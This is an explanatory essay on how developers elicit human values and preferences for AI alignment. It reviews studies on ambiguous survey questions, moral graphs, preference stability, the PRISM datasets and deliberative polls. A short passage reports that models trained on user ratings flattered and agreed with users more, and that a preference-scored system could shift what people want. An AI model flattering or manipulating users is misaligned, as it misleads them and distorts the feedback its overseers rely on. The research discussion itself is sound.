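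Suppose two workers rate how toxic an online comment is. If they answer with the ranges 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9, the ambiguity and disagreement scores are both 0.2. The disagreement score is 0.2 because the ranges do not overlap, although chance would predict an overlap of 0.2. If they answer with 0.1–0.9 and 0.2–0.8, the ambiguity score rises to 0.7 and the disagreement score falls to about −0.18. The average rating would be 0.5 in both cases.

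Chen and Zhang then add context to items with high ambiguity. When disagreement about an item is high, a new group rates it, discusses their differences online and writes a guideline for future workers. One such guideline reads "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

They tried this by having workers rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. The added context was a sentence using each word or, for a comment, the earlier one it replied to. Each item received about five ratings under each condition. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced the ambiguity score by 21.4 per cent for words and 25.7 per cent for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced the disagreement score by 22.2 per cent for words and 11.2 per cent for comments.

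A tenth of 50 is only five items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. The design partly controls for this because new workers measured the items again under both remedies. Only context significantly reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and only the guidelines significantly reduced disagreement on the most disputed ones. This suggests that the remedies had an effect beyond the change expected from measuring again.

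The remedies also had side effects. Guidelines significantly raised ambiguity for the most disputed word pairs, perhaps because they made workers think of meanings they had overlooked. Giving context for every item slightly raised average disagreement in both tasks, though not significantly by the researchers' own threshold. In a simulation that gave each of the worst items the remedy suited to it, average disagreement fell in both tasks, but again not significantly. The evidence for matching the remedy to the problem therefore comes more from the results for the worst items than from any proven overall gain.

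The method also misses the kind of ambiguity that Ana and Ben illustrate, because ranges reveal only the doubts people know they have, and neither notices that the question leaves the child's age open. Both would give narrow ranges, far apart, and they would be scored as disagreeing. Discussion might well reveal that they had assumed different ages, but then the question needs an age, not a guideline about parenting.

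### Asking for reasons

When respondents give their reasons, they can reveal assumptions they didn't know they were making. If Ana explains that a child so young cannot learn from losing screen time, the developer finds out that she had a young child in mind.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a dialogue around such explanations in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. In their main study, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respect", using a simulation of four orchards on a grid, each with an owner. One owner, the agent under study, could roam anywhere to pick apples or collect rubbish. The system grouped more than 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour by similarity and showed each participant one typical recording from each group. After each recording, participants responded to the prompt, "Does the agent act respectfully? Please explain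 your reasoning using 1-3 sentences."

GPT-4 Turbo next guesses which features the participant relied on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others to consider, such as whether the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. The participant confirms or corrects the guess and can judge the first recordings again with a revised definition. Finally, the participant answers questions about the recordings for which the system's predictions are least certain.

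A second study applied the method to ethical decisions by self-driving cars, with nine people. In both studies, participants' definitions varied widely, and the personal reward models captured them significantly more accurately than the comparison systems did. If a developer had only asked 21 people whether the AI should be respectful, nearly all of them would probably have given the same answer.

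The method combines reasons, suggestions and carefully chosen examples, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much the reasons contributed. The suggestions also risk swaying people's answers. Someone who had never thought about rubbish may add it to their definition because it matters to them, or because a fluent chatbot has just mentioned it.

### Letting a language model ask the follow-up questions

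People find it hard to anticipate what a reader will misunderstand. For example, a user who says they like articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Generative Active Task Elicitation, in which a language model writes questions for the user. Each question is based on the conversation so far and may be an invented example for the user to judge, a yes-or-no question or an open one.

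They tested it with 388 online participants in three domains:

- *Article recommendations:* which online articles the person would like to read.
- *Moral reasoning:* when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- *Email validation:* which strings of characters a program should accept as an email address, a matter on which even programmers differ.

Participants spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the conversation to predict the probability of each answer. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. For articles only, a third group labelled examples drawn at random, and a fourth labelled examples chosen to cover different topics.

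The model's questions often yielded better predictions than the paragraphs or labels did. Participants reported that answering the questions took no more mental effort than the alternatives, and sometimes less. They also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. The questions may help because a person asked to write down their view of theft, as in the bread example, may never mention whether the thief is starving or the baker is poor, but can easily answer a question about either.

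The experiment measures success by whether an elicited answer predicts the person's later judgements, which is close to what a developer needs. It provides weaker evidence about moral questions in general, because stolen bread was the only moral topic, the researchers wrote the test cases themselves, and the only alternative method tested in that domain was the participant's own paragraph. GPT-4 both asked the questions and interpreted the answers, so another model might predict judgements less accurately from the same transcript.

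### From an interview to a moral graph

The methods of Blair and Li model one person's views, while Moral Graph Elicitation, the method behind the interviews with 500 Americans, is meant to produce guidance that a whole population can share. It starts from Taylor's definition of values, which Klingefjord and colleagues make more concrete by asking what a person pays attention to when choosing. Each thing they attend to counts as part of a value if they see attending to it as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. A value is a set of such things that people use together.

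This format can distinguish views that people call by the same name. The researchers use honesty as an example: one person attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how the listener might misinterpret it, and a third to whether their own words feel true to who they are. All three might vote for "The AI should be honest" but want different replies from it.

In the interview, the participant sees a prompt and writes what ChatGPT should consider in responding. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks what they pay attention to when they make similar choices. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. If they get stuck, it asks for a story from their own life or about someone they admire.

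The chatbot condenses the conversation into a values card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit the card. One card from the parenting prompt, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide someone towards their passions. If a new card closely resembles an existing one, the system offers the participant the existing card instead, so that the same value does not appear twice.

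For the comparison, the participant reads three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser. The researchers count value A as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what mattered about B or balances it with other concerns. In one story, a person who used to instil discipline realises that the aim was a sense of achievement and that curiosity serves that aim better.

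Each value becomes a point in a graph. If a majority agree that moving from one value to another in a certain context is a gain in wisdom, an arrow runs from the first to the second. PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, then ranks the values, and an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked point. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also raises D's rank.

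The trial used three intentionally divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. In another, a parent had a ten-year-old son who played on his computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, someone wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol. The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

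Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the outcome was fair. The researchers also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than pol.is on every legitimacy question they compared.

### Does satisfaction show that the ambiguity has gone?

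These are good results for a process meant to gain public acceptance, but they are weak evidence that each card has only one reading, because a person can be content with a card that others will interpret differently.

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, and it illustrates the problem. The participant, a Christian, opened by calling abortion murder. The chatbot eventually produced a card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". The participant objected again, then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended. The printed card contains no such limit, and the researchers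 propose the graph as a target for models that serve everyone. They present the interview as a success, but it may have left a satisfied participant with a card that means something the participant had rejected.

The 89 per cent for fairness is hard to interpret because the researchers describe it in two ways. In their main account, they showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether their own value's position was fair. In an appendix, the same figure is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. People can accept a ranking as fair without agreeing with it, as a losing candidate can accept an election. As described in the main account, the question also covers only the position of the participant's own value, not the graph as a whole.

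The researchers also mixed cards from all three prompts and asked participants which ones would be wise to apply to the prompt they had chosen. Participants selected cards written for their own prompt 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other prompts 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. But if a card written for the abortion prompt seems just as suitable for the prompt about a boy who neglects his homework, it may be too general to settle what an AI should say in either case.

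The word "wiser" is also ambiguous. A participant who reads the story about discipline and curiosity might say yes for the reason the researchers intend, which is that curiosity makes clear what discipline was for. They might also say yes because they have always preferred curiosity, because changing one's mind seems mature, or because the story is well written. The researchers admit in a footnote that their stories make the intended reading more likely but do not guarantee it. The near-absence of loops shows that the answers form a consistent order, but the same order could appear if GPT-4 wrote more persuasive stories in one direction. Showing some participants the reverse story, from curiosity to discipline, would help to distinguish these explanations, because anyone who answers yes to both is probably judging the storytelling.

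Researchers could test the cards directly with a method like the one Li and colleagues used. They could take two people who had approved the same card, show them new replies to new parents, and ask which reply follows the card better. If the two people made the same choices, the card would have one reading for practical purposes, regardless of what either thought of the interview.

### The parent's question, rewritten

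In its context-free form, the question about the disobedient children quotes only the parent's one-line message and asks which of two replies is better. A specified version might read:

> A parent writes to a general-purpose AI assistant: "My son is ten and my daughter is eight. For two weeks they have ignored me when I tell them to switch off their tablets at bedtime. How should I handle it?" The assistant knows nothing else about the family. Judge only the advice, not the length or layout of the replies. Which advice should the assistant give?
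>
> - A: Set a clear rule, and take the tablets away for a day whenever they break it.
> - B: Sit down with them and find out why they don't want to stop.
> - A and B are equally good.
> - Neither. Write what the assistant should do instead.
> - It depends on something missing from this description. Write what is missing and how it would change your answer.
>
> Give your main reason in one or two sentences. Would your answer change if the children were four? Would it change if they were fifteen?

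If Ana and Ben still choose differently, the children's age no longer explains it, and their reasons may show what does. The ages appear in the parent's own message, so the reward model receives them too. If the developer had given the ages only to the respondents, the model would have been trained on the original vague prompt with a label that depends on ages missing from its input, which is another case of hidden context. A developer who wants to know how an AI should answer the vague message has to ask that directly and explain that many different parents send it and that the assistant cannot tell them apart.

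The specified question applies to far fewer cases. Covering three age groups, four kinds of misbehaviour and two standards takes 24 versions of one prompt. The results of Pitis and colleagues show a similar trade-off. The larger Llama 3 Instruct model predicted preferences with 92.5 per cent accuracy when given a criterion written for the particular prompt, 81.1 per cent when given a scenario and 79.6 per cent when given a user profile that was used for every prompt. The profile result comes from somewhat different data, so its comparison with the scenario result is only rough.

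Narrowing the standard can also remove the value judgement. The word "should" leaves open whether the children's feelings or the parent's authority matters more. "Which advice will get the tablets switched off sooner?" is much clearer, but answering it means predicting how children will behave, and two people with opposite values could give the same answer.

Pitis and colleagues observe that, at the extreme, the context could simply state that the preferred reply is B. Everyone would then agree, but only because the context's writer had already made the choice. Smaller details can also partly make the choice for respondents. If the parent's message added that the children were disobeying "for no reason", respondents would learn that a talk was unlikely to reveal anything, and more of them would probably choose the rule.

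## Do people have settled values to report?

Even an unambiguous question can get an unreliable answer if the respondent had no view before being asked. A worker comparing two pieces of advice about tablets at bedtime may never have considered how an AI should talk to parents. The worker will choose one anyway, and the record will look the same as that of someone who has thought about it for years.

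### Two views of where an answer comes from

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two views in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). Under the philosophy of articulated values, people already know what they want on most matters, and a well-made question only has to draw it out. Under the philosophy of basic values, people have ready answers only on familiar matters, and when asked about anything else, they have to work out an answer from a few general values, such as fairness or safety. Fischhoff also described positions in between, where people have thought through part of an issue.

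These views call for opposite ways of asking. If people have articulated values, the interviewer should ask neutrally and offer no help, because any help could distort the answer. If they have only basic values, they will answer a bare question with whatever comes to mind first, so the interviewer should offer several perspectives and time to think. An interviewer who wrongly expects articulated values may record precise answers that don't reflect settled views, and one who wrongly expects only basic values may talk people out of views they already hold.

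Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values when they know a subject from experience, have heard others discuss it, and face few, simple consequences. By that test, many parents have an articulated view of their own children's bedtime, but far fewer people have one about what an AI should tell thousands of parents it knows nothing about.

*Measuring Labile Values*, which Fischhoff wrote with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, had already argued that when people lack well-formed values, the way an interviewer asks about them can shape their values. It warns that the interviewer can introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. This argument became the theory of constructed preferences, which holds that people often form a preference while answering, using cues in the question.

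The classic evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, an average payoff of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, an average payoff of $3.94. The students chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

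Seventy-three per cent of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had earlier chosen the safer one. Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, but 83 per cent never chose the riskier bet and then put a higher price on the safer one. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. Asking the same students for choices and for prices would therefore give a developer contradictory accounts of what they wanted.

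Bets have little to do with morality, but similar problems affect surveys on public questions. Economists often ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, list the main complaints about such surveys: they leave out important information, they measure intentions rather than behaviour, and context biases the answers. They conclude that survey designers should help people build a defensible answer rather than try to uncover an existing one.

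### Do people repeat their own moral choices?

An answer that people construct when asked need not be arbitrary. Most people have to work out 17 times 24, for example, but they get the same result on different days. Researchers have to question the same people more than once to find out whether moral judgements are similarly steady, and surveys that collect moral preferences for AI rarely do this.

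Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to divide opinion, appeared in every session. The researchers changed the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repetition harder to notice.

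In one of the divisive pairs, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. They also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it ranges from 50 per cent (an even split) to 100 per cent (the same choice every time). In the larger study, with 52 participants, stability was at least 99 per cent on the easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent on the divisive ones. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In a smaller study of 19 people, only one pair really divided opinion, and stability on it was 89.7 per cent.

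Asking someone the same question twice would produce conflicting answers more often than these averages suggest. Someone who picks the same patient 17 times in 20 has a stability of 85 per cent, but two of their answers drawn at random will conflict 27 per cent of the time.

Participants wavered more when the decision was close. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, added the weights into a score for each patient, and found that answers were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs). This is partly circular, because they estimated the weights from the same answers, and a participant who wavers will tend to get two close scores. Haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering, because on the pair described above, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual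 choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. Complexity alone doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs also differed in all five details.

Some of the wavering may also be harmless. A person who considers two patients equally deserving can pick A on Monday and B on Friday without any change in values. The data cannot show this, because participants had no way to say that the patients were equal.

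Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all their sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models of the same person. An imaginary participant who always followed one fixed rule scored 88.6 per cent, so the method accounts for roughly half of the shortfall from 100 per cent in same-person agreement.

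The samples were small and mostly American, and the answers had no real consequences. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. But the results raise a problem for any method that chooses the questions whose answers are hardest to predict, as Blair and colleagues did to teach a system about respect. These questions are close cases, which reveal the most about where a person draws the line but also get the least stable answers.

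### What people say they want and what they reward

Values can also seem unsettled because people say they value one thing in general but reward another in a particular conversation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected both kinds of judgement from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In a survey, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were in an AI, and wrote a few sentences telling it how to behave. They then talked to AI models on topics they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards they rated how well their favourite model did on the same qualities, and how much each quality influenced their choice.

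People's importance ratings in the survey correlated only weakly with both later ratings. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations, only some of which cast doubt on people's stated values. Participants may not know in the abstract what they care about, or may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. But someone who sincerely values safety might also find none of the replies safe, or might ask for a porridge recipe, where safety hardly comes up. The weak correlation may also be partly statistical. Nearly everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, and answers that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other measures.

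Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a second study. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed them the instructions they had written in 2023 and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. Ninety-two per cent agreed that they did, although the share of the group using AI models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent.

This is weaker evidence of stability than the kidney study, because people readily approve of their own words. A proper retest would have asked them to write new instructions without seeing the old ones. When given the chance to edit, 46.8 per cent did. The edits averaged 121 characters, or about 20 words, compared with an average of 46 words for the original instructions in the full 2023 sample, though Kirk and colleagues call the edits small.

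The returning participants also talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated them out of 100. Their top-ranked model was also their highest-rated in 68.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. So even within one sitting, the form of the question changed the apparent favourite almost a third of the time. Behavioural measures, such as which model people wrote to first, matched the favourite from their explicit judgements in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases.

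### Are preferences the goal or the evidence?

Developers often treat preferences as if they were values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution is a mistake.

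A preference only puts two options in order. People arrive at that order from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty or cruelty, and someone who knows the order but not the reasons cannot tell what the person would want in a new case. People also cannot always rank their options. For example, a person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may consider neither option better, and may not think them equal either, but a forced comparison will still record one as preferred.

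Preferences also change as people learn, deliberately cultivate new tastes, or come to want less because less is available to them. If someone's preferences differ between this year and next, the preferences themselves don't determine which set an AI should satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system scored on how well it satisfies preferences could do well by influencing what people want, and the score would not show whether it had done this or respected their choices.

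Finally, an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy an AI that can produce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but the same people might say no if asked whether the AI ought to produce them, all things considered.

PRISM-X gives cause for concern about training on people's ratings. Two models trained on the 2023 ratings flattered users and agreed with them more than the model did before this training. Participants gave higher scores to conversations with more flattery, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The experiment was too short to show whether flattering replies harm people, or whether people would still approve of those replies later.

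Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. But their paper also contains a good defence of preference data as evidence about such standards. A worker who marks one reply as more helpful than another is applying a standard of helpfulness, and a reward model can learn to approximate that standard from many such judgements. They accept that a single score is adequate for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one quality off against another.

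Sophie Bridgers gives a more basic reason for human input in a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. Bridgers argues that a human value has to be one that humans hold. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action doesn't fit human values, so developers need human judgement in some form to check. Alternatives to preferences, such as values cards and role standards, also depend on asking people, who may construct those answers just as they construct a choice between two replies.

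Treating choices as evidence works only if the developer knows which standard people applied, and the bare question "Which is better?" leaves that open.

### What would count as better elicitation?

If people construct many of their answers, a developer cannot check a method by comparing its results with values that respondents already held, and has to use several partial tests instead.

| Criterion | Test using the parent's question | How a poor method could still pass |
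|---|---|---|
| Stability on retest | Ask the same people again two weeks later, with the options reordered | They remember their answer, or repeat a slogan |
| Consistency across wordings | Describe the same two pieces of advice in different words, or ask for ratings as well as a choice | They ignore the details and always favour strictness |
| Factual understanding | Check that they know what the assistant can and cannot find out about the family | They know the facts but haven't thought about what matters |
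| Endorsement on reflection | Show them their answer with the main objections, and ask whether they stand by it | They defend it because it is theirs |
| Prediction of later choices | Use the answer to predict which replies they will choose for new parents | It also predicts their weakness for flattery |
| Representativeness | Compare the respondents with the people the assistant will affect | A representative group answers carelessly |

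This list omits agreement between respondents because it is an unreliable sign of good data, although developers often report it as one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators fail to notice certain kinds of demeaning content, they will agree that it is harmless. Agreement can also be low because a clear question has revealed real differences between people.

Asking people the same question twice reveals more about whether their views are settled than measuring how much they agree with each other. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose the talk over the rule. If those 60 firmly believe in talking and the other 40 firmly believe in rules, all 100 will repeat their answers. If nobody has a settled view and each person picks the talk with a probability of 60 per cent, only about 52 will give the same answer twice (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Agreement between people is the same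 in both cases, and a reward model would learn the same scores from both.

In the kidney data, 52.9 per cent of all answers on the pair described earlier favoured Patient A. If everyone had been choosing almost at random, stability over 20 answers would have been about 60 per cent, but it was 86.4 per cent. Most of the split therefore came from lasting differences between people, although individuals also wavered.

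The criteria can conflict. People are most stable on questions where almost everyone knows the answer, so a developer who selected questions for stability would discard the hard ones that a constitution most needs to settle. Reflection can also lower stability, because a person who changes their mind after hearing a good objection will answer differently on the retest. A fair test of background reading or group discussion would therefore check whether people's later answers last, not whether they match the earlier ones.

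Flattery is a case where predicting people's choices conflicts with capturing the values they endorse. The method that best predicts which replies people choose will reproduce their preference for praise, even if they would reject that preference on reflection.

People who have studied an issue no longer resemble the public they were chosen to represent, so seeking informed judgements can make a sample less representative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately select the people most exposed to a harm to judge it, who also tend to know more about it. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) warns that participation can also increase inequality, because communities have to do the work of stating their values and some have fewer means to organise.

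Which criterion should take priority depends on how the developer will use the answer. If a reward model will score replies to ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans, predicting what people choose is a reasonable aim. If the answer will become a principle in a constitution, endorsement on reflection should count for more, because the principle will govern conversations the respondents never saw, including some where their first reaction would be a poor guide.

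## Does background reading improve people's answers?

One way to help people who have no settled view is to give them *background reading*, meaning balanced facts and arguments, before they answer. Organisers of citizens' juries and similar events have used it for decades, but usually together with group discussion, so the effect of the reading alone is hard to measure.

### Why a change of mind has more than one possible cause

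At a typical event, participants fill in a survey, read a briefing, discuss the issue in groups and fill in the survey again. If their answers change, either the briefing or the discussion may be responsible. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, complain that researchers rarely compare such changes with those in a control group.

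The usual control group, which only takes the surveys, helps show whether an event changed people's opinions, but not whether the background reading did. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed two large online events across 32 countries, with samples of 6,342 and 1,529 people. It measured how far people kept their rank when ordered from one end of opinion to the other. Participants changed rank more than the survey-only groups on 97 per cent of opinion questions in the first event and 93 per cent in the second. The survey-only groups also moved closer together in their opinions, a change that organisers without a control group might have credited to the event. But these groups received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

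To separate them, researchers need at least three groups and have to assign people to them at random. The percentages below are invented.

| Group | Between the two surveys | Support for reply B |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Nothing | 60% → 62% |
| Information only | Read a briefing | 60% → 68% |
| Information and discussion | Read the briefing and discuss it | 60% → 75% |

Here, 2 points of the change would have happened anyway, reading adds 6, and discussion adds 7. Someone who saw only the third group would attribute all 15 points to the event and couldn't tell how much came from the briefing. But even this design measures the effect of discussion only on people who have already read something. To measure its effect on people who haven't, researchers would need a fourth group that talks without a briefing.

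### Gas revenue in Tanzania

The largest experiment of this kind was about natural gas in Tanzania. Reserves discovered off the southern coast in 2010 were later valued at about fifteen times the country's annual output, and the government had to decide what to do with the money. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 areas. In a random half of these areas, they invited seven of every ten respondents to watch a roughly 30-minute video on the discovery and the arguments for and against each policy. All 702 people invited watched it.

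The researchers then invited a random 401 of the 702 to a two-day Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came. A Deliberative Poll alternates small-group discussion with questions to experts. The other 301 had only the video. Weeks later, interviewers reached 93 per cent of the original sample by phone. The researchers grouped people by whether they had been invited, even if they did not attend, so the 31 absentees could not distort the comparison.

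The table shows how far each group differed from the control group afterwards, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.022 | 0.267 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.009 | −0.036 |
| Support for cash payments to citizens | −0.011 | −0.288 |
| Support for social spending over infrastructure | 0.030 | 0.129 |
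| Support for transparency | 0.016 | 0.141 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.129 | 0.333 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.288 would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 39th percentile of support for cash payments. The video alone raised scores on the knowledge quiz but had no statistically significant effect on any policy opinion. The event had clearly significant effects on opinions about exports, cash payments and social spending, and a marginally significant effect on opinions about transparency. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, rather than information, changed people's minds, and repeat this in the published version, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022).

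The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. For exports, the margin of error around the video's effect runs from about −0.16 to 0.12, which rules out an effect as large as the event's but not a small one. But the event provided more information as well as discussion. Participants spent two days questioning experts, and they learned more than people who only saw the video. (Sandefur and colleagues say in one place that the two groups' gains in knowledge were statistically indistinguishable, but estimates of 0.333 and 0.129 suggest otherwise.) The experiment compares half an hour of video with the same video plus two days of talk, expert answers and attention to the subject, so it doesn't show what two days of reading would have done.

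The quiz also tested facts such as when and where the discovery happened and roughly how much money it would bring in. Knowing where the gas lies isn't a reason to change one's mind about cash payments. The survey questions may have supplied more useful facts than the quiz tested. In one question, respondents heard that Norway strictly limits what it spends from oil and gas each year so that the money lasts, while Ghana has loose limits so that it can spend more now. Everyone in the control group heard this too, so the video had less to add.

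### Other attempts to separate reading from talk

An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, supports the same conclusion as the Tanzanian one. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes how Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues sent 133 people a balanced briefing on two local issues, an airport expansion and a plan for towns to share tax revenue. The researchers then randomly chose which issue each group discussed first, and surveyed everyone after that session. People who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had received the same briefing but not yet discussed it had not changed theirs at all.

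Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. This fits Fischhoff's view that people have ready answers only on familiar matters. But the sessions again included questions to experts, and people may not have read the briefing they were sent, so the effects may not come from reading.

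James Fishkin worked on both experiments and owns the trademark on Deliberative Polling, which he has assigned to support research at Stanford. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, although the Tanzanian team registered its main outcome measures before the event.

The best-known evidence on the other side is Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin* (2003), which studied a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road in Queensland, Australia. Jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer think this is because people argue with themselves about evidence as they take it in, which they call "deliberation within". If they are right, a developer could get much of the benefit of a jury without bringing anyone together.

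One small jury cannot establish this. It had no control group, so nobody knows how jurors' views would have changed without the evidence or without the discussion. The same jurors heard the evidence first and then discussed it, which favours the information phase because those who had already changed their minds had less reason to do so again. The discussion may also have helped in ways that attitude change doesn't measure, such as making jurors surer of their new views.

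Background reading does better in research on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which also measures more than whether people's answers change. In *Scrutinizing the impact of CCS communication on opinion quality*, Daamen, Terwel and colleagues (2011) call people's answers about this little-known technology "pseudo-opinions" because they are mostly unstable and inconsistent. One alternative is the information-choice questionnaire. In *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, 995 Dutch people took the role of policymakers who had to meet the country's energy demand in 2030 while halving its carbon dioxide emissions. They evaluated expert information on seven options and their consequences.

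ter Mors, Terwel and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of techniques used to collect informed public opinions about CCS*, gave identical facts to people who then either completed such a questionnaire or joined a focus group. The questionnaire produced opinions that were more consistent, more stable and more confident, although the focus groups did reasonably well too. Stability and consistency are among the signs of better elicitation discussed earlier. Confidence is a weaker sign, since a person can be confidently wrong. This comparison shows that working through information alone can produce better opinions than discussing it. It doesn't show how much the information itself helped, because everyone received it.

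These results conflict less than they seem to, because "reading" covers different activities. People in New Haven received a briefing they could ignore, people in Tanzania watched a video once, and the Dutch respondents had to judge each consequence. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) tested this difference on the topic of immigration reform, with several hundred constituents of two US senators. One group was given videos and other information but could skip them. Another had to watch the videos and work through a questionnaire about the trade-offs. A third discussed the same material online.

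People who had to work through the trade-offs benefited more than those who only had access to the information, and discussion had almost twice the overall effect of working alone. The benefits included satisfaction, knowledge, emotional reactions and whether people thought they had changed their minds, so the result doesn't reflect only the quality of opinions. Still, it suggests that a developer who uses a briefing should ask respondents to do something with it, such as rate each consequence, rather than just link to it above the question.

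### Correcting a fact or changing a value

When a briefing does change an answer, it may have corrected a factual belief the answer depended on or changed what the person considers important, and the difference matters for an AI.

Suppose a developer asks whether an AI assistant should alert the child-protection authorities whenever a parent's message suggests that they have hit their child. Let *p* be the share of alerts that would be correct, *b* the good that a correct alert does and *c* the harm that a false one does. If nothing else matters, a respondent should say yes when

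$$p \cdot b > (1-p) \cdot c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Clara thinks a correct alert does four times as much good as a false one does harm, so she wants alerts as long as more than 20 per cent are correct. She guesses that 60 per cent would be correct, so she says yes. Then she reads that in a trial only 5 per cent of alerts were correct, because most of the messages came from novelists, students and adults describing their own childhoods. She should now say no, although her values haven't changed.

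Another briefing might give no figures but describe a father who lost custody for a month after a false alert. Clara still guesses that 60 per cent of alerts would be correct, but now thinks a false alert does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Her threshold rises to 80 per cent, so she says no again.

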